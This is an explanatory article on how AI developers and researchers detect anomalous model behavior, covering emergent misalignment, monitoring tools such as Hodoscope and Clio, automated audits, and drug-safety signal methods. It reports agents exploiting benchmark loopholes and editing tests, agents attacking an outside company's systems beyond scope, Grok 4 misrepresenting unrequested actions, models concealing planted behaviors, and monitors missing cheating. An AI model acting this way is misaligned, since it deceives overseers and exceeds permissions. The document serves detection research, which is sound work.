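# How institutions detect and respond to anomalous AI behavior

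## What makes AI behavior anomalous

AI behavior is anomalous when the people responsible for the system did not expect it and their existing categories do not describe it. A well-known case is Sydney, the moody persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. More recently, several of OpenAI's models habitually brought goblins into their metaphors. Developers cannot write a test for behavior nobody has imagined, so they often first notice it through a complaint, a joke among staff or a vague unease. Laboratories, outside evaluators and regulators then have to decide whether to investigate, usually before anyone knows the cause.

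### How developers build and check a chat model

A chat product such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a network of simple computing units. Training, not a programmer, sets the strength of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development process into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A language model is given the start of a document and has to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue a news article or a forum thread but does not yet work well as an assistant.

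Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. Nobody specifies that behavior line by line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that "you're sort of growing it."

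A persona is the stable character, tone and apparent values that a model shows in conversation. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore compares a pretrained model to an author with a large cast of characters. In this theory, post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Many recent models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Investigators can read this text afterwards, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

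Before a release, developers run evaluations, which are planned tests of a model's abilities or behavior, usually with a score. At OpenAI, experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model, which they call "vibe checks," and red teams try to provoke bad behavior. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version and the company looks at their ratings and usage. After release, developers get user feedback and use monitors, which are programs (often AI models themselves) that read another model's activity and flag some of it for review. For big launches, the developer describes its safety testing in a public system card. Most of these checks compare the model with something a person specified beforehand. Only open-ended testing and users' own remarks leave much room for findings that no one planned to look for.

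### Three meanings of the word

Sometimes "anomalous" means only that a behavior is statistically rare. Language models choose words partly at random, so they will sometimes produce unlikely outputs. If a model answers an English question in Portuguese once in every million conversations, it will do so about a thousand times in a billion. Engineers would record these as language errors and would not change their view of the model.

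"Anomalous" can also describe behavior that fits no existing category. Such behavior may be common, as the goblin habit eventually was, and it may be consistent with what engineers believe, since reward signals are supposed to influence style.

A behavior is anomalous in a stronger sense when it conflicts with the accepted account of how the system works. Developers expect that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task will change how it does that task and little else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that contradicted this expectation. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick cash, and advocated human eradication. Researchers call this effect emergent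 misalignment, where misalignment means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend.

Each of those answers fits a category that safety teams already used, such as dangerous content. No category covered the link between the code and the model's answers on other subjects, and the accepted account gave no reason to expect it. A reviewer who reads single answers will therefore find a known kind of harm but miss the anomaly, which appears when someone compares the model before and after fine-tuning across many subjects.

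Under the definition at the head of this section, behavior is anomalous if it departs from expectation and fits no existing category, whether or not it is rare. The sharpest kind of departure is an outright conflict with the accepted account, but behavior can also surprise people who had no real account of it.

### Bugs, known failures, misuse, abilities and incidents

A software bug is a fault in instructions that a programmer wrote, and in principle someone can find the faulty line. AI products contain plenty of ordinary code, so a bug may well be the cause of strange output. Engineers also speak of model bugs, which arise in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes these as showing up in a collapsing evaluation score or a spiking training metric and pointing back to a specific change. An anomaly may not be traceable to a specific change in this way.

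Invented facts, or "hallucinations," are a known failure of AI models. Nobody can predict which false statement a model will produce next, but some are expected, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists them among its reliability problems. Even a very odd false statement can belong to this known category. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised to deliver a customer's order by hand and said it was wearing a blazer and tie.

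Misuse starts with the user. A model that writes malicious code on request is following instructions, which may be dangerous but is easy to explain. Misuse is harder to distinguish from anomalous behavior when the user's input prompts the model to act strangely. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's response with the opening of a thought about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal of runaway AI in fiction. Someone who saw only the continuation might take it for a confession, but it looks much more like the completion of a familiar story when read with the inserted opening.

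New abilities can also emerge unpredictably. When a model solves a problem its developers thought was out of reach, their forecast was wrong, but the result can still be measured on the existing scale as a higher score.

An incident is an event that caused harm, or nearly did, and that a rule or policy requires someone to record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding benchmark instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent acknowledged in its chain of thought that the exploit was "outside intended scope." The attack was serious, and Axios could immediately label it as misalignment. An anomaly may harm nobody and break no rule, in which case incident procedures will not detect it. The two categories overlap when behavior that nobody can classify also causes harm.

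### Why the label depends on the observer and the date

The same output can look anomalous to one observer and expected to another. If a model states that the United States has 38 states, a user will see an invented fact. Researchers who know that the model was fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds will be puzzled, because nothing obvious connects the birds to the states. Marks and colleagues consider the answer roughly what one should expect, because a speaker who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Training on the names therefore shifts the Assistant toward a nineteenth-century character, for whom 38 was once the right number.

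Whether a behavior counts as anomalous depends partly on the date, because an anomaly becomes a known category as people name and explain it. Emergent misalignment is partly through this change. By November 2026, Domingues and colleagues had defined it as an increase in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes, that appears on prompts and in content outside the training subject, and that reflects a real change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. They also built a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight behaviors, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and applied it to eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. An engineer who encounters the effect can now look it up. The category may still be too coarse, since the same tests showed that models with nearly equal overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

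Researchers can also name an anomaly without agreeing on its cause. Some hold that the fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already latent in the model. Others attribute the behavior to the intent or context that the training data imply, or to properties of the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation is based on different code, data and models, and researchers cannot yet test the explanations against one another.

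Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sounds more settled. *The persona selection model*, its plain-language summary of the theory, discusses a related result in which training a model to cheat on coding tasks led it to express a desire for world domination. Anthropic calls this "shocking and bizarre" on its surface, but explains that a person who cheats may well be malicious, so the model generalizes to a malicious character. The theory also fits the finding that broad misalignment no longer follows when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing bad code on request isn't evidence of malice. This finding supports the theory better than an after-the-fact explanation would, but an account based on the intent implied by the data would predict the same result. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their theory is. Whether emergent misalignment is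 still an anomaly therefore depends partly on which theory one accepts.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described this passage from anomaly to category as the normal course of discovery. Discovery begins when scientists recognize that nature has violated the expectations set by their shared theories and methods (their "paradigm"), and it ends only when "the anomalous has become the expected." Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays began with a screen that glowed when it should not have. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow without discovering anything, and Röntgen himself needed seven more weeks to establish what he had found.

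### How expectations hide what does not fit

To explain such near misses, Kuhn cited a psychological experiment. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe through a tachistoscope, a device that shows a picture for a precisely timed instant. Each student saw five cards, of which one to four were trick cards with the color reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black three of hearts. The experimenters showed each card three times at 10 milliseconds, three times at 30, and so on in steps up to one second. After every exposure, the student reported everything they had seen. Two correct answers in a row counted as recognition.

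On average, the students recognized normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114 milliseconds. They had recognized every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7 percent of the trick cards by one second.

The students' errors in Bruner and Postman's card experiment are more instructive than their delay in recognizing the trick cards. At some point 27 of the 28 students mistook a trick card for an ordinary one, confidently calling a red six of spades, for example, the six of spades or the six of hearts. Half of them described red trick cards as an in-between color such as purple or "rusty black." Sixteen were temporarily unable to make sense of what they saw, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Some students had a "sense of wrongness" before they could say what was wrong, much as some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a GPT-4o update in April 2025 was slightly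 off. Six focused on a real but secondary clue, the position of the symbols on the card, and two of those six never identified their card. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Bruner and Postman thought this tendency for a guess to become fixed after minimal confirmation was perhaps the greatest barrier to recognition.

Students recognized trick cards faster after seeing other trick cards, but not after seeing only normal ones. They needed 360 milliseconds when a trick card was the first card they saw, and 420 when they had seen only normal cards before it. After one trick card they needed 230 milliseconds for the next, and after two or three they needed 84. The overall average of 114 milliseconds is lower than any mixture of these figures in the proportions the students saw, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

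Kuhn took the experiment as a model of scientific discovery, "either as a metaphor or because it reflects the nature of the mind." At first people perceive only what they expect, even in circumstances where they will later notice an anomaly. Then they become aware that something is wrong and gradually adjust their categories. Kuhn thought scientists still need expectations, because only someone who knows precisely what to expect can recognize that something has gone wrong, and a more precise theory makes anomalies easier to detect. By that standard, the study of AI behavior is poorly equipped to recognize anomalies. Its theories are so loose that observations seldom contradict them, and Marks and colleagues admit that it is often difficult to judge whether a given behavior counts for or against their own theory.

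Bird (2012), in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, recalls that philosophers of Kuhn's day ignored his use of such experiments, partly because they were not used to drawing philosophical conclusions from laboratory results. A more specific objection is that the card experiment does not show people resisting the unexpected. Bruner and Postman had painted their cards by hand and got a slightly muddy red, so a student who reported "brown" spades may have been accurate. In 1969, Kempen, Hermans and colleagues repeated the experiment with 28 students and properly printed colors, as described in *The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception*. The students no longer reported in-between colors. The researchers concluded that expectations affect what people answer when they have seen too little, not what they see. Horner and Tung (2011), in *Playing Cards with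 Thomas Kuhn*, re-examined the experiment and judged their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities." FORRT's catalogue of replications lists their result as mixed in its entry for *On the Perception of Incongruity*.

The objection counts against Kuhn's suggestion that the experiment reveals the nature of the mind, but it does less to weaken the practical point. Kempen and colleagues found as many confident misidentifications as Bruner and Postman had, and the same benefit from earlier trick cards. Their evidence that the errors arise in answering rather than in seeing came largely from a separate test with nonsense syllables, which they did not repeat with cards. If a reviewer is shown a red six of spades and logs it as "six of spades", the log omits the anomaly whether the reviewer misperceived the card or misreported it.

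Kuhn's historical cases do not depend on perception. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier each tested an unfamiliar gas, later called oxygen, with the standard procedure for "the goodness of air." They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and chemists expected from experience that any other gas would leave more. The new gas also left about one volume, so both men identified it as a form of air. They had read the instrument correctly, but no result of the procedure could have indicated a new kind of gas. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost no gas remained.

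## Finding behavior that nobody has named

Most monitors of AI systems can detect only the kinds of misbehavior that someone listed in advance. A developer draws up a list of faults, such as leaking private data or tampering with tests, and the monitor compares each record of a model's activity with that list. A new kind of misbehavior matches nothing on the list, so the monitor classifies the record as normal.

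An AI judge with broad instructions could in principle notice a fault that nobody listed, but *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a case in which one did not. The benchmark SWE-bench asks an AI agent to repair a known bug in real software. In some outdated copies of the test environment, the software's version history still contained the official repair, and an agent could find it by running `git log`, which lists past changes. The researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step." When they described the trick and asked again, the same model flagged the action immediately.

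This was one action from one run, shown to one judge, and the first response was reasonable. Programmers run git log every day, and here it was cheating only because the history happened to contain the answer. But a new kind of misbehavior will often look like an ordinary step and be wrong for a reason the reviewer does not yet know. To find it, an investigator needs some other way to choose which records to read.

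### Comparing one group with the others

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope, a tool for what they call unsupervised monitoring, which means searching a model's activity for distinctive patterns without saying beforehand what counts as misbehavior. They assume that misbehavior is usually uneven. For example, one model might exploit a loophole that others miss, or a model might act differently on one set of tasks than on another. Hodoscope finds actions that are more common in one group of records than in the rest, and a person decides whether they are a problem.

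The software first splits each agent's run into single actions, such as opening a file or running a command. A language model then summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, and leaves out the names of files and programs. Two agents that look up a function in unrelated projects should therefore get nearly identical summaries. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Finally, the t-SNE algorithm arranges the embeddings as dots on a flat map, with similar actions close together.

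Hodoscope then measures how crowded each part of the map is for each group. It places a small smooth hill over every dot, adds up the hills and scales the result so that each group's total is one, which makes groups of different sizes comparable. The density difference at a point is the group's own density minus the average density of the other groups. For the first of k groups, at point p:

Δ₁(p) = f₁(p) − [f₂(p) + f₃(p) + … + fₖ(p)] / (k − 1)

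Suppose three models take the same test. On the map, the spot for copying from the version history has a density of 0.30 for the first model and 0.02 and 0.04 for the others. The others average 0.03, so the difference is 0.27, and Hodoscope colors the spot red. The spot for running tests, which every programmer does, has densities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.51. The difference is −0.03, so the spot doesn't stand out. But if all three models copied from the history, with densities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.32, the difference would be zero, and the copying wouldn't stand out either.

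A reviewer can explore the map by clicking on red areas or can follow a suggested reading order. For the suggested order, Hodoscope gives each action a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the density difference, then multiplies the weight by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. An action with a weight of 0.4 that lies 1.5 units away scores 0.6, so it comes before an action with a weight of 1 that lies 0.1 units away and scores 0.1. The reviewer therefore sees examples of several distinctive patterns instead of many similar examples of one.

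The researchers tried Hodoscope on three collections with more than 63,000 actions in total. The first came from Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. Among 15 models, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of version-history commands. It had been copying the original code from the project's history, a previously unknown loophole in Commit0. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 62.5% to 50.0%, and three other models also lost about 12 points each. All the scores are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 projects. If so, the smaller drops amount to two projects each, and chance variation between runs could account for some of that. MiniMax-M2.5's drop of five projects and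 its longer running time are much stronger evidence that it had relied on the loophole.

The other two finds were rediscoveries. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly. Comparing GPT-5's work on these tasks with its work on the original, solvable versions revealed clusters of edited tests and special-case code. In the SWE-bench records, the history trick stood out when the researchers compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models, although git log made up only 2.0% of iQuest-Coder-V1's actions. Two of the three researchers behind Hodoscope had also helped to create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. Even the trick discovered in Commit0 was already known, though not on that benchmark. Hodoscope has found misbehavior without a description of it, but has not yet found a kind that nobody had seen before.

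To measure how much effort the method saved, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. They repeated the count with parts of the method removed, averaging over ten runs that each used a random half of the data.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
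| No density weighting at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Weaker AI models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope cut reviewing effort by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on SWE-bench and 23 on ImpossibleBench, compared with random reading. The saving is smallest on Commit0 because 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on it were cheating, so a random reader soon finds one. These figures exclude the effort of choosing the right group to review, which on Commit0 meant choosing one model out of 15.

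Removing the comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the cheating actions were rare. In the other two collections, the cheating actions formed such dense clusters that reading the crowded parts of one group's map worked almost as well as comparing groups. The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, because without them actions can cluster by software project instead of by purpose. Standard outlier detection did poorly because it cannot distinguish a one-off action from a repeated pattern found in only one group.

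Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, because an oddity that every group shares won't show up in the comparison, as in the third case of the worked example. Comparing a laboratory's newest models with one another would miss a habit that all of them had picked up in training, while adding an older model might expose it. A fault that occurs in a single run may be too rare to form a cluster. The summaries describe what an agent did but not how it phrased things, so a habit of speech such as the goblin metaphors would probably be lost at the first step.

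Once a reviewer has named a pattern, ordinary monitors can look for it, but adding examples to a strong monitor's instructions can make it less accurate. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to the instructions of several AI judges, which already told the judges to look for cheating and never to excuse edited tests. For GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, the chance of rating a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one rose from 62% to 68%. For GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger judge, it fell from 97% to 93%. With the alarm set so that 5% of honest runs triggered it, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. A strong judge can evidently find blatant cheating from a general description.

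### Following the user's mood

In a chat product, users' reactions are another clue. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this use of their data. An AI judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. It then considers whether anything ChatGPT did could have caused the change and writes a diagnosis, with quotations as evidence. AI models then group the diagnoses by theme.

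Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Sheahan gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many of the selected conversations contained a violation. People also become upset for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the judge has to look for a cause.

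Some of the faults are hard to see without the user's reaction. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, which could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user said all their data had gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to continue instead of taking the obvious next step, though any one of those messages would look harmless on its own.

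Most of Sheahan's published examples, however, were unforeseen cases of faults that OpenAI already had categories for. ChatGPT confidently gave the wrong location for an earthquake, for instance, and promised to work in the background when it could not. The method does not need a list of faults in advance, but its judge still has to classify the behavior as misaligned, while with Hodoscope a person makes that decision.

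OpenAI tested judges of different strength on a mixture of real conversations and staged attacks, in which faults were more common than in ordinary use. Each judge rated the severity of the faults it found from 0 to 7. GPT-5 found more of the real faults than o3 while avoiding false alarms, and o3 did better than o1, which was then only about a year old. The stronger judges' severity ratings were also closer to those of human experts. Sheahan expects detection to keep improving with the models. But the experts could only label faults they recognized, so the test does not measure how well a stronger judge finds faults that the experts would miss.

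The search starts with users' unhappiness, so it is poorly suited to finding behavior they enjoy. A model that flatters people or encourages a pleasant delusion may make them more cheerful, and an amusing habit of speech would hardly show up. The method is also weak when the harm falls on someone outside the conversation. OpenAI's judge flagged a probable romance scam, but only because it mistook the distress in the user's draft messages for the user's own. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch." The method would have almost no evidence to use when an agent works for hours without hearing from anyone.

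### Sorting conversations into clusters

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents Anthropic's system of the same name as a way to search for "unknown unknowns" across millions of conversations without having people read them. The system does not depend on how the user feels. A model first extracts a chosen attribute from each conversation, usually the task the user wants done. Clio converts these descriptions into embeddings and groups them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A model then gives each cluster a title and summary, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and move down to "writing a dark comedy."

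On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the correct categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. It found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. The company also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections, because staff could not anticipate every risk.

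Clio can also check other monitors. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning conversations were and compared the ratings, cluster by cluster, with the output of its safety classifiers. The two mostly agreed, but the classifiers had been flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful, and they often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation.

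To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how private information might leak from Clio's output, gives an example minimum of 50 conversations. Anthropic lifts this restriction for safety investigations and lets a small number of staff trace results to individual accounts. Even then, Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

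The choice of attribute matters as much as the size of the cluster. Grouping conversations by what users ask for is good at finding unexpected users. In all three abuses that Anthropic describes in detail, people used Claude as a tool. Strange behavior by the model itself might appear in conversations about recipes, legal advice and computer code, and Clio would scatter it among those clusters. An analyst could have Clio extract something about Claude's replies instead, such as their tone or imagery, but would first need some idea of what to look for.

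### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one AI model tries to provoke a behavior in another, whereas analysts of real conversations have to wait for users to trigger it. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short written scenario called a seed instruction. An auditor model plays the user and invents the surrounding situation, including the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

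Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a run with 181 seed instructions, two auditor models and three judges, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each tested model. Deception was one of the scored traits, and the scores showed that xAI's Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. When researchers read the transcripts, they found a more specific pattern that was not on the list of traits. Grok 4 took actions that nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

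An auditor improvises, so a conversation can go somewhere the seed's writer did not plan. Open-ended conversation has produced surprises before, including Claude's "spiritual bliss" exchanges. But the search starts from situations that people thought of, and the judge scores traits that people named. The Petri team brainstorms widely, drawing on real incidents and other research, and treats each new seed as another chance to find an unknown failure. It also warns that a model's absolute score depends on how many seeds could bring out the trait, a number it calls "largely arbitrary." A low score may only mean that few seeds gave the behavior a chance to appear.

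Audits also assume that a model behaves during a test as it would in real use. Many models can tell when they are being tested, and may then act more cautiously. For Petri 2.0, the team rewrote its seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested, but they also made temptations appear later and among more mundane material, and some models missed them altogether. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) supplied the auditor with real system prompts, tools and code. Its measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

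To measure how often such searches succeed, researchers need models whose hidden behavior they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses. With conversation alone, one of the guesses was right about 37% of the time, and the best additional tools raised the figure above 50%.

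The investigator easily found habits that appeared in nearly every reply, but often missed those that appeared only in a particular setting. One model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers extravagantly and treated everyone else normally. It helped to have the tested model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic," and when the investigator sent these back, the effusive praise appeared. The model had learned the trigger along with the behavior, so it could supply a clue that the investigator would not have guessed. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had already named each behavior the investigator was trying to find, and behavior that nobody has named could be harder to find.

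### Asking the model about its habits

Models can sometimes report more about their training than they normally do. Before the AuditBench models were trained to conceal their behaviors, those trained on documents describing the behavior disclosed it on about 51% of test questions, and those trained on example conversations did so on about 9%. Two methods from 2026 are meant to make such disclosures more reliable.

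Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known habit such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that each copy would describe its own habit when asked. The same adapter can be attached to a new model made from the same base. On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter also worked on a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of its reward signal and conceal that it was doing so. This model reported 16 of 52 related behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it. It never mentioned the aim that connected them, which was to score well on the reward signal, so the method can reveal behaviors without revealing their cause.

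Introspection adapters also produce false reports. When a model has none of the planted behaviors, the adapter tends to report behaviors from its own training examples, and even a modest rate of false reports would overwhelm an auditor who screened many healthy models. Adapters are also worse at detecting habits that were in the base model before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors and found that the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after its training, but in 8% and 10% when the base model already had them. As with Hodoscope, a trait shared by every model in the comparison is less likely to show up, although the adapter still reported these behaviors some of the time.

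*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) presents SAR, a method that trains a separate adapter for each model examined. SAR compares the model's internal activity on its own fine-tuning data with its activity on neutral text. The difference gives a direction that should represent what the model learned. SAR then trains the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another constraint makes the model describe the learned behavior instead of performing it.

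Kutsyk and Zieliński tried both methods on seven models with hidden behaviors and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the target behavior. SAR succeeded on 66% of questions on average, and the introspection adapter on 39%. The adapter was erratic, scoring 100% on a model that slipped French phrases into its replies and zero on one that switched entirely to French. Of all answers, 29% described invented habits under SAR, compared with 59% under the adapter. These figures came from an AI judge. When independent raters labeled answers, SAR's advantage shrank to a factor of between 1.3 and 1.7.

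SAR needs the fine-tuning data, but it may reveal habits that an auditor would miss by reading that data. One of the tested models was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions, but it went on to give false answers more widely. Its answers under SAR described this wider tendency to say untrue things. The AI judge classed 420 of 500 answers as broad descriptions of this kind, though raters accepted only about 30% of such verdicts across the models they checked. A test on the French-switching model gives clearer evidence that SAR does more than repeat the data. SAR succeeded on at most 8% of questions early in fine-tuning, when the model had been trained on examples but had not yet acquired the habit, and on more than half once it had.

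Both methods assume that fine-tuning introduced the habit and that the model can put its internal representation of the habit into words. Outside auditors often have neither the model's weights nor its fine-tuning data. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes a more direct approach, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. It argues that earlier comparisons failed to isolate the unusual differences that auditors want. One of its two techniques keeps only the strongest component of the change in the weights, where implanted behaviors seem to be concentrated. It too requires a base model without the habit.

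### Seeing an oddity and calling it normal

A reviewer can dismiss the right evidence even after a search method finds it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their auditing tools separately from the investigator and found that tools which reliably produced revealing evidence often failed to improve the investigator's results. Sometimes the investigator used a good tool only five or ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. Sometimes it pursued false leads, or saw the hidden behavior and treated it as incidental. Bruner and Postman's students made a similar mistake when they looked at the trick card and reported an ordinary one.

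*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) examined this kind of mistake in three small open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Each model repeatedly called the same software tool, which almost always worked. In the part of the study about recognition, Mao gave the models a note saying that the tool had already worked about 1,000, 2,000 or 10,000 times in a row. The tool then failed once, returning a result with, for example, an invalid checksum (a number used to detect corrupted data). Mao read 72 replies about the failure and sorted them by whether the model described the event as unusual, described it as normal, or did some of both.

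The models differed most when they had to comment immediately and nobody had told them that the tool had failed. Llama called the event unusual in two of three replies and hedged in the third. Mistral hedged in all three. Qwen called the event normal twice and hedged once, even though it accurately described the same faulty checksum that Llama had flagged. In one reply it wrote, "No unusual events occurred." A model can evidently notice a detail without recognizing it as an anomaly, so a monitor that records only the final verdict would omit Qwen's description of the checksum. When the models commented later or on a whole batch of calls, they tended to call the failure normal or hedge, and Qwen called it normal in 17 of 18 replies.

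Three replies per model are too few to estimate how often each model makes this mistake. The models have seven or eight billion parameters each, far fewer than the largest current systems, and most of the successful calls before the failure were text that Mao's software had written to save time. The models were also commenting on a tool they were using themselves. An AI judge may do better because it reviews another model's behavior and is usually told to be suspicious.

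When Mao told the models that a failure had just occurred and asked for a comment at once, all three called it unusual every time. Under the other conditions, telling them about the failure did not ensure that they would call it unusual. Mao announced the failure in nine of Qwen's 18 cases under those conditions, and Qwen still called the event normal in at least eight of the nine.

The unanimous result matches the change in Claude Opus 4.6, which recognized the git log trick once it had a description. In both cases, however, the added information included the verdict as well as the facts. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether Claude would have recognized the problem if told only that the version history contained the official fix. Mao's models did have a fact without a verdict, the tool's long record of success. When they had to comment immediately without an announcement, only Llama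 called the event unusual outright.

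## How medicine, public health and aviation sort weak signals

A single report of something odd is usually weak evidence. If a patient develops liver trouble after starting a new drug, the cause may be the drug, a virus or another medicine. Drug regulators, epidemiologists and aviation authorities collect such reports anyway, because many reports together may reveal a pattern. All three have done this for decades and have learned what makes the reports misleading.

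### Drug safety and the proportional reporting ratio

Clinical trials usually include too few patients to reveal rare side effects, so regulators also rely on reports from ordinary use. In Britain, doctors, pharmacists and patients can report a reaction to the Yellow Card scheme even if they only suspect that a drug caused it. Regulators call these reports spontaneous because they do not come from an organized study.

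In drug safety, a signal is a hint in the data of a hazard that nobody may have recognized. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a simple statistical aid for finding signals in the Yellow Card database. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, compares how large a share of one drug's reports mention a particular reaction with the same share for other drugs. The following numbers are invented:

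| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 6 | b = 194 | 200 |
| Other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (6 / 200) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3

Liver injury's share of reports is therefore three times as large for the new drug as for the other drugs. Six reports could still be a coincidence, so analysts also calculate chi-squared, which measures how far the counts are from what they would expect if the drug made no difference. In that case the new drug would have about two reports of liver injury. For each of the four cells, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts, then divides by the expected count. The first cell gives (6 − 2)² / 2 = 8, and the other three add almost nothing. Chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more only about 5% of the time.

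Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. The invented drug meets all three criteria. When they applied these thresholds to 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports, they got 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, which suggests the method detects real reactions. Another 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

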